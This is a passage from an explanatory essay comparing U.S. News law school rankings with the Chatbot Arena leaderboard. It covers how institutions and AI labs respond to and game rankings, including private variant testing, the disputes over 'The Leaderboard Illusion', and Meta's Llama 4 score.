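- **How well outsiders can judge for themselves.** Stake contrasts law applicants with car buyers, who can take a test drive, know whether they care about fuel use, and learn from earlier purchases. Nobody buys two law degrees.
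- **What superiors do with the rank.** A president who ties a dean's budget or job to it brings the ranking into every meeting, while one who ignores it gives the dean some room.

### The same mechanisms in an AI lab

Each mechanism would leave different traces in an AI lab, which the right-hand column below lists. Most of them would be inside the company. The entries in the middle column have been documented, at least at some law schools.

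| Mechanism | In law schools | Sign in an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audiences | Applicants follow rank | A rank in a launch announcement or a pitch to investors |
| Coloured opinions | Reputation drifts towards past rank | Votes that change when voters see the models' names |
| Budgets | Administrators consider rank | Computing time or staff granted for reaching a place |
| Resemblance | Admissions favour test scores | Expected votes as a training goal or release criterion |
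| Magnified gaps | Alarm over a few places | A release delayed over a gap within the margin of error |
| Unscored qualities | Teaching and diversity lose out | Other tests shortened, or overruled by a vote score |
| Self-policing | Staff watch the median | A staff target, or a habit of checking the rank daily |

Only the first of these signs is easy to find in public. When Google announced Gemini 2.5 in March 2025, it mentioned that the model had entered Arena's ranking in first place. Such an announcement is weak evidence of how a lab made its model, since a marketing department can quote a result that the engineers never aimed for.

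A release criterion would be better evidence, because it applies before the model is finished. Suppose a lab has two variants, one with a vote score ten points higher and one that makes fewer factual errors. If the lab releases the first and its records give the score as the reason, the ranking has changed the product, unless the lab would have released that variant anyway. A staff target has a wider effect, since it influences many small choices that nobody records. Interviews with employees, internal launch documents and job advertisements could reveal such a target.

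The comparison with law schools fails most clearly for reputation surveys. A professor who fills in the U.S. News survey sees each school's name, but Arena's votes are blind, so a model's past rank can't directly influence them. Some voters may recognize a model by its style, and a few may favour it for that reason, but this influence is much weaker than that of a list of famous names.

A ranking could indirectly reinforce itself through votes from Arena's one-model conversations, which favour the company whose model wrote the earlier part. If visitors tend to start these conversations with a highly ranked model, its maker would gain votes because of the model's rank. This would affect later scores only to the extent that Arena's correction for the advantage falls short, which Arena could check by comparing scores from these conversations with scores from fully blind contests.

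Rankings also affect budgets differently at law schools and AI labs. A law school dean depends on a university for funding, while a lab with paying customers has revenue that doesn't pass through anyone who needs to look at a ranking. Such a lab can also see whether customers stay, complain or leave, and can privately compare model variants on its own users. It can therefore discover that a model popular on Arena is unpopular with people who use it for work, whereas a dean had no other yearly figure that applicants trusted as much as the ranking.

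However, these private tests make reactivity harder to trace from outside. A lab that selects models by its own users' approval may end up with the same long, friendly answers as a lab that selects them for Arena votes, so a model's match with voters' tastes is weak evidence that Arena shaped it. A change that helped the model on Arena but not with the lab's own customers would be stronger evidence.

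A law school also keeps its name and reputation for decades, and at the rates Stake estimated, an echo takes years to have its effect. Labs replace their models within months, and a new model enters Arena without any votes, so a lucky score for one model does not carry over to the next the way a school's good year did.

A lab can carry advantages from one model to the next. First place may bring in users, whose feedback may help train the next model. Labs that enter more models may also learn more from Arena's votes, since access to the data is unequal. The ranking could then become a self-fulfilling prophecy, with an early lead helping a lab build better models later. Showing this would require evidence that rank attracted the users, that their feedback improved the next model, and that the lab could not have obtained similar feedback elsewhere.

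Commensuration and resemblance are the mechanisms most likely to carry over from law schools to labs, because neither depends on this history. An Arena score puts a cheap, fast model and a slow, expensive one on the same scale, and a factual error doesn't lower a model's score if the voter fails to notice it. A manager will find one public number for every rival as convenient as a trustee finds a law school's rank. Resemblance requires only that somebody at the lab wants to rise in the ranking and knows what voters like.

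How strongly they act should depend on the lab. An established lab with loyal customers probably feels less pressure than a law school did. A young company that has few customers and needs to raise investment is probably more exposed, because it has little revenue to offset a poor rank and investors may know of it only from the table. Such a lab, if ranked just outside the top few places, resembles the access school near its tier boundary. An outsider looking for release criteria or staff targets based on votes should start with labs in that position.

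## Finding the money and staff time that moved

A dean or a manager may talk about a ranking constantly without changing much because of it. Changes in money and staff time are stronger evidence, because an organization that spends more of either on improving its rank usually has less for something else. An outsider should therefore look for activities that lost money or staff time as well as those that gained them.

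### What law schools gave up

Both sides of the shift are visible in scholarships, where aid for high LSAT scores grew while aid for financial need shrank.

Many law schools also mailed glossy brochures only to administrators and professors at other schools, who might fill in the U.S. News reputation survey. Many spent more than $100,000 a year on this. Administrators told Espeland and Sauder that the money would have been better spent on salaries, scholarships, new programmes or lower tuition, but most felt they couldn't risk a fall in the ranking. Most also admitted that they rarely read other schools' brochures, and one dean put them straight in the recycling. The interviews produced no evidence that the brochures worked.

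Careers offices shifted staff time rather than money. Staff said they now spent much more time finding out whether every graduate had a job, and less on advising students, contacting employers and mentoring. Some also described a conflict of interest when a student had a poor offer. She might do better to wait, but the school's figures would look better if she accepted before the reporting date. Staff who failed to improve the figures risked losing their jobs.

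A law school's accounts probably wouldn't show that a careers counsellor had moved from meeting students to phoning last year's graduates, because the salary is the same either way. Espeland and Sauder learned of this change by asking people what they did all day, but nobody can work out from those interviews how many hours or dollars law schools moved in total.

### University budgets under rankings

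Statistical studies of universities provide totals but less detail about daily work. In the early 1990s, U.S. News began to list many more colleges. The economists Jin and Whalley compared public colleges that were new to the list with those that had always been on it and those that stayed off it. Spending per student at the newly listed colleges rose by about 3% relative to the others, and state funding per student rose by about 7%. Tuition revenue hardly changed.

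Most of the new money therefore came from state governments. According to NBER's summary of the study, states responded more strongly where citizens were politically active, cared about higher education and bought the magazine at newsstands. But Inside Higher Ed reports that exposure in the ranking reduced private funding by an average of 11% at the newly listed colleges between 1987 and 1995. Donors may have expected the state to pay, or colleges may have put less work into fundraising. Jin was confident that the ranking caused these changes, but would not predict that a college rising in the ranking today would get more state money, because the study covered only one period.

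More spending need not come at the expense of teaching. Colleges that U.S. News gave a numbered place increased their spending per student more than unranked colleges did, by about $4,300 at national universities and $3,300 at liberal arts colleges. They changed their budgets mainly in instruction. This is a more favourable picture than the law school interviews give, but both can be accurate, since a college can spend more on instruction while its careers staff still chase graduates for statistics.

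Higher spending on instruction also doesn't guarantee better instruction. Kelchen (2013) points out in *Burning Money on the Quad?* that the U.S. News formula rewarded educational spending whether or not the college used the money well. The title comes from a law professor's joke to his dean that a bonfire of cash would improve the school's rank. Kelchen, who calculates a rival ranking for the magazine *Washington Monthly*, concedes that it has a similar flaw because it rewards spending on research. To find out whether the extra money helped students, a researcher would have to measure something outside the formula, such as what students learned.

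### Why rewarding one task can harm another

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of this problem in 1991. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The teacher has a reason to spend more time preparing pupils for the test and less on things it doesn't cover, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

In a simple version of the model, a worker has two tasks and finds an hour of one as tiring as an hour of the other. The employer pays $\alpha_1$ for each unit of effort on the first task and $\alpha_2$ for each unit on the second. The worker chooses the efforts $t_1$ and $t_2$ to maximize

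$$\alpha_1 t_1 + \alpha_2 t_2 - C(t_1 + t_2)$$

where $C$ is the personal cost of the total effort. The worker will divide effort between the tasks only if both pay the same. If the employer can't measure the second task, $\alpha_2$ is zero, and even a tiny bonus for the first draws all the effort away from the second. Holmström and Milgrom showed that an employer who needs both tasks may therefore do best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus, provided the worker will do a reasonable amount of work without one. This can be true even when the employer measures the first task perfectly, so better measurement of the ranked quality won't necessarily solve the problem.

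An AI lab would not react so drastically. Customers still reward qualities that a ranking leaves out, and each further improvement in one quality tends to cost more than the last. Suppose a lab has 100 units of effort, and puts $a$ into a ranked quality and $b$ into an unranked one. Its users receive a value of

$$V = 2\sqrt{a} + 2\sqrt{b}$$

One more unit of effort adds about $1/\sqrt{a}$ to the value if the lab spends it on the ranked quality and about $1/\sqrt{b}$ if it spends it on the other. These gains are equal when the lab spends 50 units on each, which is the best split and gives a value of 28.3.

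Suppose the ranking doubles the lab's reward for the ranked quality, while users get no more from it than before. The lab then maximizes $4\sqrt{a} + 2\sqrt{b}$. It shifts effort until $2/\sqrt{a} = 1/\sqrt{b}$, which makes $a$ four times $b$, a split of 80 and 20. The ranked quality rises by 26% and the unranked one falls by 37%. Total value falls by 5%, to 26.8.

The size of the extra reward matters a great deal:

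| Reward for the ranked quality | Split of effort | Ranked quality | Unranked quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times normal | 55 / 45 | +5% | −5% | −0.1% |
| 1.5 times normal | 69 / 31 | +18% | −22% | −2% |
| 2 times normal | 80 / 20 | +26% | −37% | −5% |
| 5 times normal | 96 / 4 | +39% | −72% | −17% |

A mild reaction to a ranking does almost no harm in this example, because a lab near the best split loses about as much on one quality as it gains on the other. The average loss of only 5% also hides a 37% fall in the unranked quality, which a user who depends on that quality would notice.

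The result depends on the lab having a fixed amount of effort. If it could hire any number of people at a constant wage, it would raise the ranked work from 50 units to 200 and leave the unranked work at 50. Users would lose nothing, but the lab would overspend. The value to users minus staff costs would halve, at the wage that previously made 50 units of each the right choice. Skilled researchers and computing time are scarce, so a real lab is probably somewhere between these two cases.

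The example also assumes that users value both qualities equally. If they had always valued the ranked quality twice as much and the lab had failed to notice, the same move from 50/50 to 80/20 would increase the total value by 5%. A shift of staff towards a ranked quality therefore doesn't prove harm, and someone has to find out what users wanted to judge its effect.

There is also no employer who can reduce the reward for a high rank, as one could reduce a bonus. The reward comes from customers, applicants and investors, and none of them decides how large it is. A manager can still weaken the incentive inside the organization by refusing to tie staff targets or pay to the rank.

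### When competing labs become alike

The multitask model describes one lab's choice, but labs also respond to one another. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, a paper from November 2026, ask whether a shared evaluation pushes them all towards the same kind of model. In their model, $N$ labs invest in capabilities such as mathematics, coding and science, and each lab has its own way of turning investment into capability. Lab $i$ tries to maximize

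$$u_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\sum_k w_k\,\sigma(\theta_{i,k} - \theta_{j,k}) - c_i$$

Here $\theta_{i,k}$ is the lab's level in capability $k$, and $w_k$ is that capability's weight in the evaluation. The function $\sigma$ turns a lead over a rival into a chance of winning, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and $c_i$ is the cost of everything the lab invests. Each lab wants a high average win rate at a low cost.

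This formula leaves out any special reward for first place, although headlines and short lists of models probably make first place valuable. It also can't distinguish labs that compete for leaderboard rank from labs that ignore every leaderboard and compete for customers who compare models themselves. Raman and colleagues say they don't assume labs aim at any particular ranking.

They look for an equilibrium, a set of investments that no lab could improve on by changing its own. If all labs turn investment into capability in the same way, there is an equilibrium in which they invest identically and build equally capable models. Labs with nearly the same methods also invest nearly identically, as long as a small difference between them doesn't greatly change their choices.

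Labs with different strengths may specialize. In one of the paper's examples, two labs compete on two equally weighted capabilities, and each lab is four times as productive in one of them. Each invests only in its strong capability, winning two-thirds of the contests there and a third of those in the other. Each lab therefore wins half of all contests, the same share it would have won if neither had invested. Their spending cancels out in the ranking, much as law schools' scholarships did, but users get two better models.

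In another example, two labs invest in entirely different things, yet their models end up with almost exactly the same balance of capabilities. One real lab might improve its model's coding by paying programmers to write examples, and another by letting the model practise against automatic tests. Similar models are therefore poor evidence of similar budgets. In the theory, labs with similar methods come to invest in similar things, but even labs with different methods can end up with similar models if the rewards lead them to the same mix of capabilities.

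Raman and colleagues then examined Arena's scores for 422 models from 59 organizations, from March 2024 to September 2026. They compared the labs' relative strengths across eight categories, such as coding and creative writing, after adjusting for each lab's overall performance and each category's average. The labs' patterns of strengths were hardly more alike than randomly shuffled ones. Google and Meta were relatively strong in creative writing and weak in coding and mathematics, while OpenAI and Anthropic were relatively strong at following instructions.

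The labs improved most where they were weak, so they may have worked on their weaknesses. For every extra 10 points by which a lab trailed its best rival in a category, its next leading model gained 4.8 more points there. This estimate is based on the 106 times that one of 12 labs got a new top-scoring model. Chance could explain some of the gain, since an unluckily low score tends to be followed by a higher one. To measure this effect, Raman and colleagues split a set of 116,257 votes at random and compared the halves, and found that chance produced a gain of only about 1 point per 10.

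Scores also moved closer together between July 2024 and September 2026. The gap between the leader and the 10th model shrank by 53%, and the gap between the leader and the 50th shrank by 66%. Use on OpenRouter spread across more labs as well. The effective number of labs, a count that gives little weight to those with tiny shares, grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026.

These results ease the fear that Arena would turn all models into copies of one another, but they don't rule out a change that all labs made together. If every lab had moved staff from checking facts to making answers more charming, the differences between labs could have stayed the same, and Arena's scores, which only compare models with one another, would not show the shift. Removing each category's average would also hide a shift by all labs towards one category. Raman and colleagues say that their data do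 not establish that evaluation caused the patterns they found.

The crowding may also give labs more reason to pursue a higher rank, even if customers care no more about rank than before, because the same small gain in votes now moves a model past more rivals.

### Evidence about the labs' own spending

A lab's internal documents would be stronger evidence than any of these models. A budget, a staff target or a set of instructions to contractors that named a leaderboard would show that the lab paid for work on its rank. The next best evidence is testimony from the people who did the work, especially if they can say what they would otherwise have been doing. A company's denial deserves some weight if it includes details that others can check, but a lab accused of chasing votes has an obvious reason to deny it. Much of the public evidence is less direct than any of this.

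Records of what labs submitted to Arena are some of the better evidence because they show what labs did. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before a release. Someone had to make and submit those variants, so Meta put at least some effort into Arena. The number doesn't show how much, since a variant can be a small adjustment to an existing model, and a lab would try several versions for its own customers anyway.

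Arena replied that it publishes a score only for the model a lab releases, so labs can't simply report their best test result (Willison, 2025, *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*). Willison objected that a lab could still test dozens of models and release the winner. Neither Arena nor Willison said how many people worked on the test models.

Payments to Arena are easier to count. Arena began selling evaluations in September 2025, and by early 2026 its revenue was running at $30 million a year, according to Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision*. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the rate had reached $100 million by June. Even that is small for the industry. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone expected nearly $10 billion of revenue from ChatGPT in 2025. Not all of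 Arena's revenue comes from the pursuit of a better rank, since its customers include companies that don't build models, and a lab may buy an evaluation to find faults it wants to fix. Labs would spend more on improving their rank internally, through post-training staff, contractors and computing time.

People who do business with the labs make bolder statements. In *Investing in LMArena* (2025), Anjney Midha of the investment firm a16z wrote that leading labs release a model on Arena when they need to know whether it works. Midha was announcing an investment in Arena and had reason to make it sound indispensable. Edwin Chen, whose company Surge AI sells training data and evaluations to labs, told the podcast Unsupervised Learning that optimizing for Arena was "basically optimizing for clickbait" (*CEO of Surge AI Edwin Chen on Why Frontier Labs Are Diverging*, 2025). Surge's evaluations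 compete with Arena's. That labs pay attention to Arena is more believable because both men assume it while disagreeing about whether Arena is good for models, but neither says how much work a lab moved.

Nathan Lambert, who teaches and writes about post-training, has no such product competing with Arena and gives reasons on both sides. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) writes that raising scores is expensive, but that labs know how to do it much better than anyone knows how to build a meaningful test. That would make scores an attractive target for a manager with money to spend. But in a lecture, *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert also recalls a week in February 2026 when Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models. The differences in their headline test scores were too small to show which model to use, and people found out by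 working with them. A lab that expects customers to choose this way has less reason to pay for a few extra points.

### Separating the ranking from competition for users

OpenAI shifted resources to ChatGPT in December 2025, and in this case both the work that gained resources and the work that lost them are public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in a memo that *The Wall Street Journal* obtained. Teams held daily calls, and some employees switched projects temporarily. OpenAI paused its work on advertising, on agents for shopping and health, and on a personal assistant called Pulse, according to Invezz (2025).

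The reason is much less clear. Google's Gemini 3 had just become the first model to score above 1,500 on Arena, but Gemini was also attracting users, and Fortune noted that OpenAI needed growing revenue to satisfy its investors. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* lists the aims as speed, reliability, personalization and answering a wider range of questions. These improvements could both win votes on Arena and keep customers, so OpenAI might have done the same if Arena had never existed.

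To separate the two explanations, a researcher needs a measure of demand that doesn't come from votes. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has suggested OpenRouter's usage figures as a ranking in their own right, because its customers pay for real work and have a reason to choose well. Willison warns that one very large customer could distort them. With usage figures for each kind of task, a researcher could extend the calculation that Raman and colleagues made:

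$$\text{improvement} = \beta \times \text{gap in votes} + \gamma \times \text{gap in use} + \text{other factors}$$

Suppose a lab trails one rival in creative writing votes but not usage, and another in coding usage but not votes. $\beta$ will be large if labs mostly improve where they trail in votes, and $\gamma$ will be large if they mostly improve where they are losing customers. But a poor rank may drive customers away, in which case $\gamma$ includes some of the ranking's influence. $\beta$ may also include responses meant only to protect sales, since votes may reveal a weakness months before customers leave.

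Arena's decisions offer a better test, because they can change the reward for a task overnight without changing what customers want. Suppose a lab has 20 people improving its model's work on spreadsheets and 20 on presentations, and demand for both is growing equally. Arena then opens a ranking for spreadsheets, and six months later the lab has 32 people on spreadsheets and 26 on presentations. The presentations team's growth suggests that the lab would have added about six people to each team anyway, so the ranking accounts for roughly the other six people added to the spreadsheet team.

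This calculation would mislead if Arena had opened the list because interest in spreadsheets was about to grow. The researcher should check whether the spreadsheet team was already growing faster beforehand, and whether labs without a model on the new list also hired for that work. The researcher can also study what labs did when a list closed, as Arena's short-lived ranking for complete web applications did. A lab that moved people onto web applications when the list opened and off them when it closed, while its customers kept asking for such applications, would have been following the ranking. A few months is a short time to reorganize permanent staff, so contractors' assignments would probably show the change sooner.

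A lab can use private evaluations to learn what voters dislike about its model, and fixing those problems is ordinary product work. The lab's behaviour after it reaches first place is more revealing. If its private results still show the same complaints but it moves the team to another ranking, it was working to improve its rank.

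## Recognizing gaming

Gaming raises a score without improving the quality that the score is meant to measure. A law school has improved if its employment rate rises because more graduates found work, but not if it has only started to count weekend jobs in bars. When an AI lab assigns ten engineers to work on its model's spreadsheet skills, the model will probably get better at spreadsheets, so the move probably isn't gaming, whatever the lab's motive.

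Motive doesn't determine whether something is gaming. A dean who cares only about rank may still hire excellent teachers. An admissions officer may put applicants with low test scores into evening classes because they work during the day.

Some acts are partly gaming and partly improvement. A law school that hires its unemployed graduates as research assistants for two months makes its employment statistics look better, but the graduates also get some pay and experience. People can also disagree about what a score is meant to measure. A lab that trains its model to write friendlier answers has improved the model if Arena is meant to measure which answers people like, but if Arena is meant to measure how useful the answers are, and they contain the same mistakes as before, the lab is gaming the ranking. Arena describes its mission as truthful evaluation "grounded in real-world uses", which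 is closer to measuring usefulness.

A rough test for gaming is to repeat the measurement slightly differently, for example by changing the measurement date, including a group that was left out, or collecting new votes. A real improvement should mostly remain, while an advantage that came from gaming should shrink or disappear.

### How law schools raised their numbers

Espeland and Sauder's interviewees described many tactics that fail this test, often at schools other than their own.

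Several tactics raised a law school's reported median LSAT score. U.S. News at first counted only full-time first-year students, so a school could keep low scores out of its figures by admitting people to a part-time programme or giving them probationary places. Suppose a school has 200 new students and moves the 40 with the lowest scores into a part-time programme. The median of the remaining 160 is the score that was at the 60th percentile of the full group. If the original scores were normally distributed around 158 with a standard deviation of 4, the reported median rises by one point, although the same 200 people attend the school. A school could also admit a smaller first-year class and fill the empty seats a year later with transfer students, whose LSAT scores did not count.

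Employment figures were easier to game because the magazine accepted almost any job. Schools that counted only legal work looked worse than schools that also counted graduates working as waiters and shop assistants, so they had a reason to adopt the looser definition. Some schools also briefly hired their own graduates around the date of the count, nine months after graduation. A school with 250 graduates, 20 of them out of work, has an employment rate of 92%. If it hires 15 of the 20 for six weeks, the rate rises to 98%, but it may fall back to 92% when those jobs end.

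The student-teacher ratio counted only professors who were teaching in the autumn, so some deans encouraged professors to take their leave in the spring. A school with 600 students and 40 professors, ten of whom take a semester of leave each year, would have 17.1 students per professor if five were away in the autumn, and 15 if all ten waited until the spring. Students would get the same amount of teaching over the year, but they might have a worse choice of courses in the spring.

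All these figures could be accurate under the magazine's definitions, so a dean could defend each of them to an auditor, and the tactics could spread without anyone deciding to lie. The tactics also penalized honest reporting, because schools that kept to the stricter definition fell behind schools that didn't.

### False figures and how they came to light

Some institutions went further and reported false figures. Villanova University's law school announced in February 2011 that, for several years before 2010, staff had knowingly given false LSAT scores and grades to the American Bar Association, which accredits law schools. The university discovered the problem itself and made it public soon after a new dean took over.

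In August 2011, the University of Illinois ethics office received a tip about the law school, which had advertised a median LSAT score of 168 and a median GPA of 3.81 for its new class. The true figures were 163 and 3.70. Investigators hired by the university found that the head of admissions had falsified figures for six of the ten classes they examined. He had also helped set up a legal way to influence the same medians, a programme that admitted Illinois undergraduates with high grades on condition that they did not take the LSAT. Their grades raised the median GPA, and they had no test scores to lower the median LSAT.

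U.S. News ranked the online degree from Temple University's business school first for four years in a row. For the 2018 ranking, the school reported that all 255 new students had submitted scores on the GMAT, the usual admission test for business schools, when only 50 had. The difference mattered because U.S. News gave full credit for a school's average score only if at least three-quarters of the students had submitted scores. Staff noticed the false figure after the ranking came out, and the school informed the magazine. A jury later convicted the dean of fraud.

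Columbia University was the only one of the four that someone outside its administration caught by using public records. Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor there, published an analysis in February 2022, when Columbia shared second place among national universities. Columbia had reported that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. Thaddeus counted classes in the university's online directory and estimated a share between 63% and 67%. In September 2022 Columbia corrected the figure to 57.1% and blamed outdated or incorrect methods, but did not admit that anyone had intended to deceive.

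The other three cases came to light because an insider noticed and spoke up. Similar false reports may have gone undetected elsewhere, especially those about test scores, which outsiders could not look up in a directory, so we can't tell from four known cases how common false reporting was.

### Private testing on Arena

An AI lab can choose which models to enter in Arena and how many, but it can't falsify its score as Illinois falsified a median, because it doesn't report the score itself. *The Leaderboard Illusion* is the most extensive audit of how labs made these choices. It combines records of about two million contests with data on 243 public models from 42 organizations, mostly between January 2024 and April 2025.

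Arena's published records leave out private tests, so the researchers had to find those themselves. From January to March 2025, they ran a program that started 5,864 contests on Arena, about 150 a day, and asked each unnamed model what it was and who had trained it. To avoid affecting the rankings, the program voted only for ties, and Arena also discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity.

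A model's answer about who made it is imperfect evidence, since the model may have learned to call itself by another company's name. Some of Arena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT. But most of the models that named Meta did so many times, in one case 73 times, while a few did so only once or twice. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon on the main ranking, and 16 more from Meta on the ranking for models that read images. They found none from academic labs.

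Quick changes at the top of a leaderboard may be another sign of private testing. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and a different Google model took the lead a day later. Nobody trains a large model from scratch in a week, so Google probably had several versions ready.

The audit shows that Meta had the opportunity to pick the variant with the most votes, but it could not establish what scores the private variants received or why Meta chose the one it released. According to the abstract of the published version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, one provider tested 27 variants before making one public, which ranked second.

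### What choosing the best variant adds

Suppose a lab submits several variants that are all equally good. Their scores will still differ, because each variant meets different voters with different prompts. If the lab releases the one with the highest score, it also selects the one with the most luck. When the errors follow a bell curve with standard error $\sigma$, the best of $N$ scores will on average exceed the true quality by

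$$\text{expected gain} = c_N\,\sigma, \qquad c_2 \approx 0.56,\quad c_{10} \approx 1.54,\quad c_{27} \approx 2.00$$

With a standard error of 11 points, chance alone adds about 6 points to the best score among two variants, 17 among ten and 22 among 27. A 22-point lead corresponds to a win rate of only 53%, but it could be worth many places, because just 39 points separated first from twentieth place on Arena in November 2026.

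The standard error depends on the number of votes. For a model that meets opponents of similar strength, it is roughly 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, so 1,000 votes give an error of 11 points. More votes for each variant leave less room for luck:

| Equal variants tested | Gain with 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each | With 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
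| 10 | 17 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points | 7 points |

The researchers tried this on Arena itself in March 2025. They submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names without telling Arena the copies were identical. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, which Arena published when it was called LMArena, correctly objected that the two scores had overlapping margins of error. The margins were about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap between identical copies is unremarkable. But the gap also illustrates the original complaint, because a lab that sees both scores can publish the higher one, an option that a lab with a single entry doesn't have.

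The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models ranked between them. A 38-point gap would seldom arise by chance with margins of error that size, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version.

Real differences like this change what a lab gains from testing. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the standard error is still 11. The highest measured score will then be about 46 points above the average variant's true score. About 35 of those points are real, meaning voters would keep preferring the chosen variant, and the other 11 are luck. Whether the 35 points count as gaming depends on whether voters prefer that variant because it is more useful or because its style is more pleasing.

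### The dispute over the size of the gain

The second version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two simulated gains that can't both be right. A summary of findings puts the gain from testing ten variants at about 100 points, while the main text and an appendix put the gain from twenty at about 50. Neither figure appears in the abstract of the published version or in the conference slides by Singh, Nan and colleagues.

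Both figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ. A gain of 50 points from twenty variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, and a gain of 100 from ten requires about 65. LMArena objected to the larger figure, pointing out that the researchers had chosen the spread themselves and that nothing in Arena's data supported it. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of what Meta or Google gained.

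Arena and the paper differ by only a few points on the gain from pure luck. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives 14 for 50 equal variants with 3,000 votes each. An appendix to the paper gives nearly 18, because its approximation is too high for numbers of variants in this range.

They disagree more about how long the advantage lasts. LMArena replied that the bias soon disappears, because Arena keeps collecting votes after a model's release and these new votes played no part in choosing which model to release. Under its earlier rule, Arena could announce a score once a model had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. If all those votes came from the test period, the luckiest of 27 equally good variants would have started about 16 points too high. Another 2,000 votes would cut the excess to about 8 points. So the advantage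 is temporary, but it is greatest at launch, when journalists report the rank. Arena said it planned to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, if the lab had tested more than ten models in parallel.

The paper calls private testing an undisclosed policy for preferred companies, but LMArena says its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed. LMArena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all providers could test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy was not entirely clear. A small lab could therefore have had the same right as Meta without knowing it.

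Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere or its research arm, and Cohere's models compete on Arena. The paper discloses this and says the study began after Cohere noticed that one of its models was appearing in few contests. Willison called it "quite a salty" paper but found its evidence on private testing persuasive. Arena, which had its reputation to protect, replied that Cohere had itself tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. The paper gives the number as six, and says that Cohere submitted its private variants to measure the benefit of doing so and had never submitted any before.

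### Unequal sampling and removals

The audit's other findings concern Arena's own decisions, including which models meet in each contest. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in 34% of the contests the researchers sampled, compared with a maximum of 3.4% for models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit lab.

These are the highest values from samples of 100 to 200 contests a day, so they exaggerate the usual difference, but a tenfold gap is too large to be chance. LMArena said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. New models also appear more often because LMArena needs votes to rank them. Both practices are sensible, and both favour companies that release many strong models.

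Appearing more often makes a model's score more precise without raising its expected value, and it gives the lab more prompts and votes to learn from. The paper estimates that Google received 19.2% of Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%. Eighty-three models with published weights together received 29.7%, and another 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. Private variants also increase a lab's share. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Labs can train on this data, which the researchers tested in a separate experiment.

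LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9% of its contests, not the 8.8% it attributed to the researchers. In the paper's second version, the two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, so this disagreement is now small. The remaining question is whether two companies should receive about as much data as 124 open models combined.

Arena also retires models. In March and April 2025, 205 of the 243 public models averaged ten or fewer contests over the whole period studied, although Arena publicly listed only 47 models as retired. The share with so few contests was 80% for models whose makers keep the weights private, 87.8% for those with published weights and 89% for fully open-source ones. The differences are modest and may partly reflect the models' age and quality. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly.

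Removing a model can distort the ranking because visitors' requests change over time. The share of prompts in English fell from over 80% in April 2023 to just over half by January 2025. A retired model that was good at Russian would not have benefited from the growth in Russian prompts. In a simulation with four invented models and two kinds of task, the final order changed when one model dropped out halfway, before the second task became common. The researchers chose the win rates themselves, so the simulation shows that removals can distort a ranking, but not how much they distorted Arena's.

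### Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of models whose weights anyone could download. In its announcement, Meta advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for one of the models, Maverick, which was enough for second place. Meta also said there that an experimental chat version had earned the score, but the Maverick that people could download was a different model.

Users soon noticed that the experimental and downloadable versions of Maverick wrote differently. Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could judge for themselves. It also added the downloadable version to the ranking, where it entered in about 32nd place. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It added that Meta's interpretation of Arena's policy did not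 match what it expected from providers.

Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants, and that the chat version was one of them. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who then led its work on generative AI, denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He attributed people's trouble reproducing its results to differences between cloud services, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. Those differences might explain some bad answers from the downloadable model, but they can't explain why a different model had the high score.

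Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. LeCun said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was very upset and lost confidence in everyone involved.

LeCun was senior enough to know what people inside Meta believed, but he did not run the team that built Llama 4. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he was also leaving to found a company, and he had fallen out with Meta over the direction of its research. The central fact doesn't depend on his testimony, since Meta's own label showed that the ranked model was a special version. LeCun also claims that the substitution was deliberate and extended to other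 tests.

Llama 4 is the clearest documented case of gaming by an AI lab. People read the score as a measure of the model they could download, but what Meta did to raise the score did not improve that model. The case resembles the law schools' part-time programmes in that Meta's label was accurate but most readers missed what it meant. However, it was a single release, and the attention it attracted may have made other labs more careful.

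### Manipulating the votes

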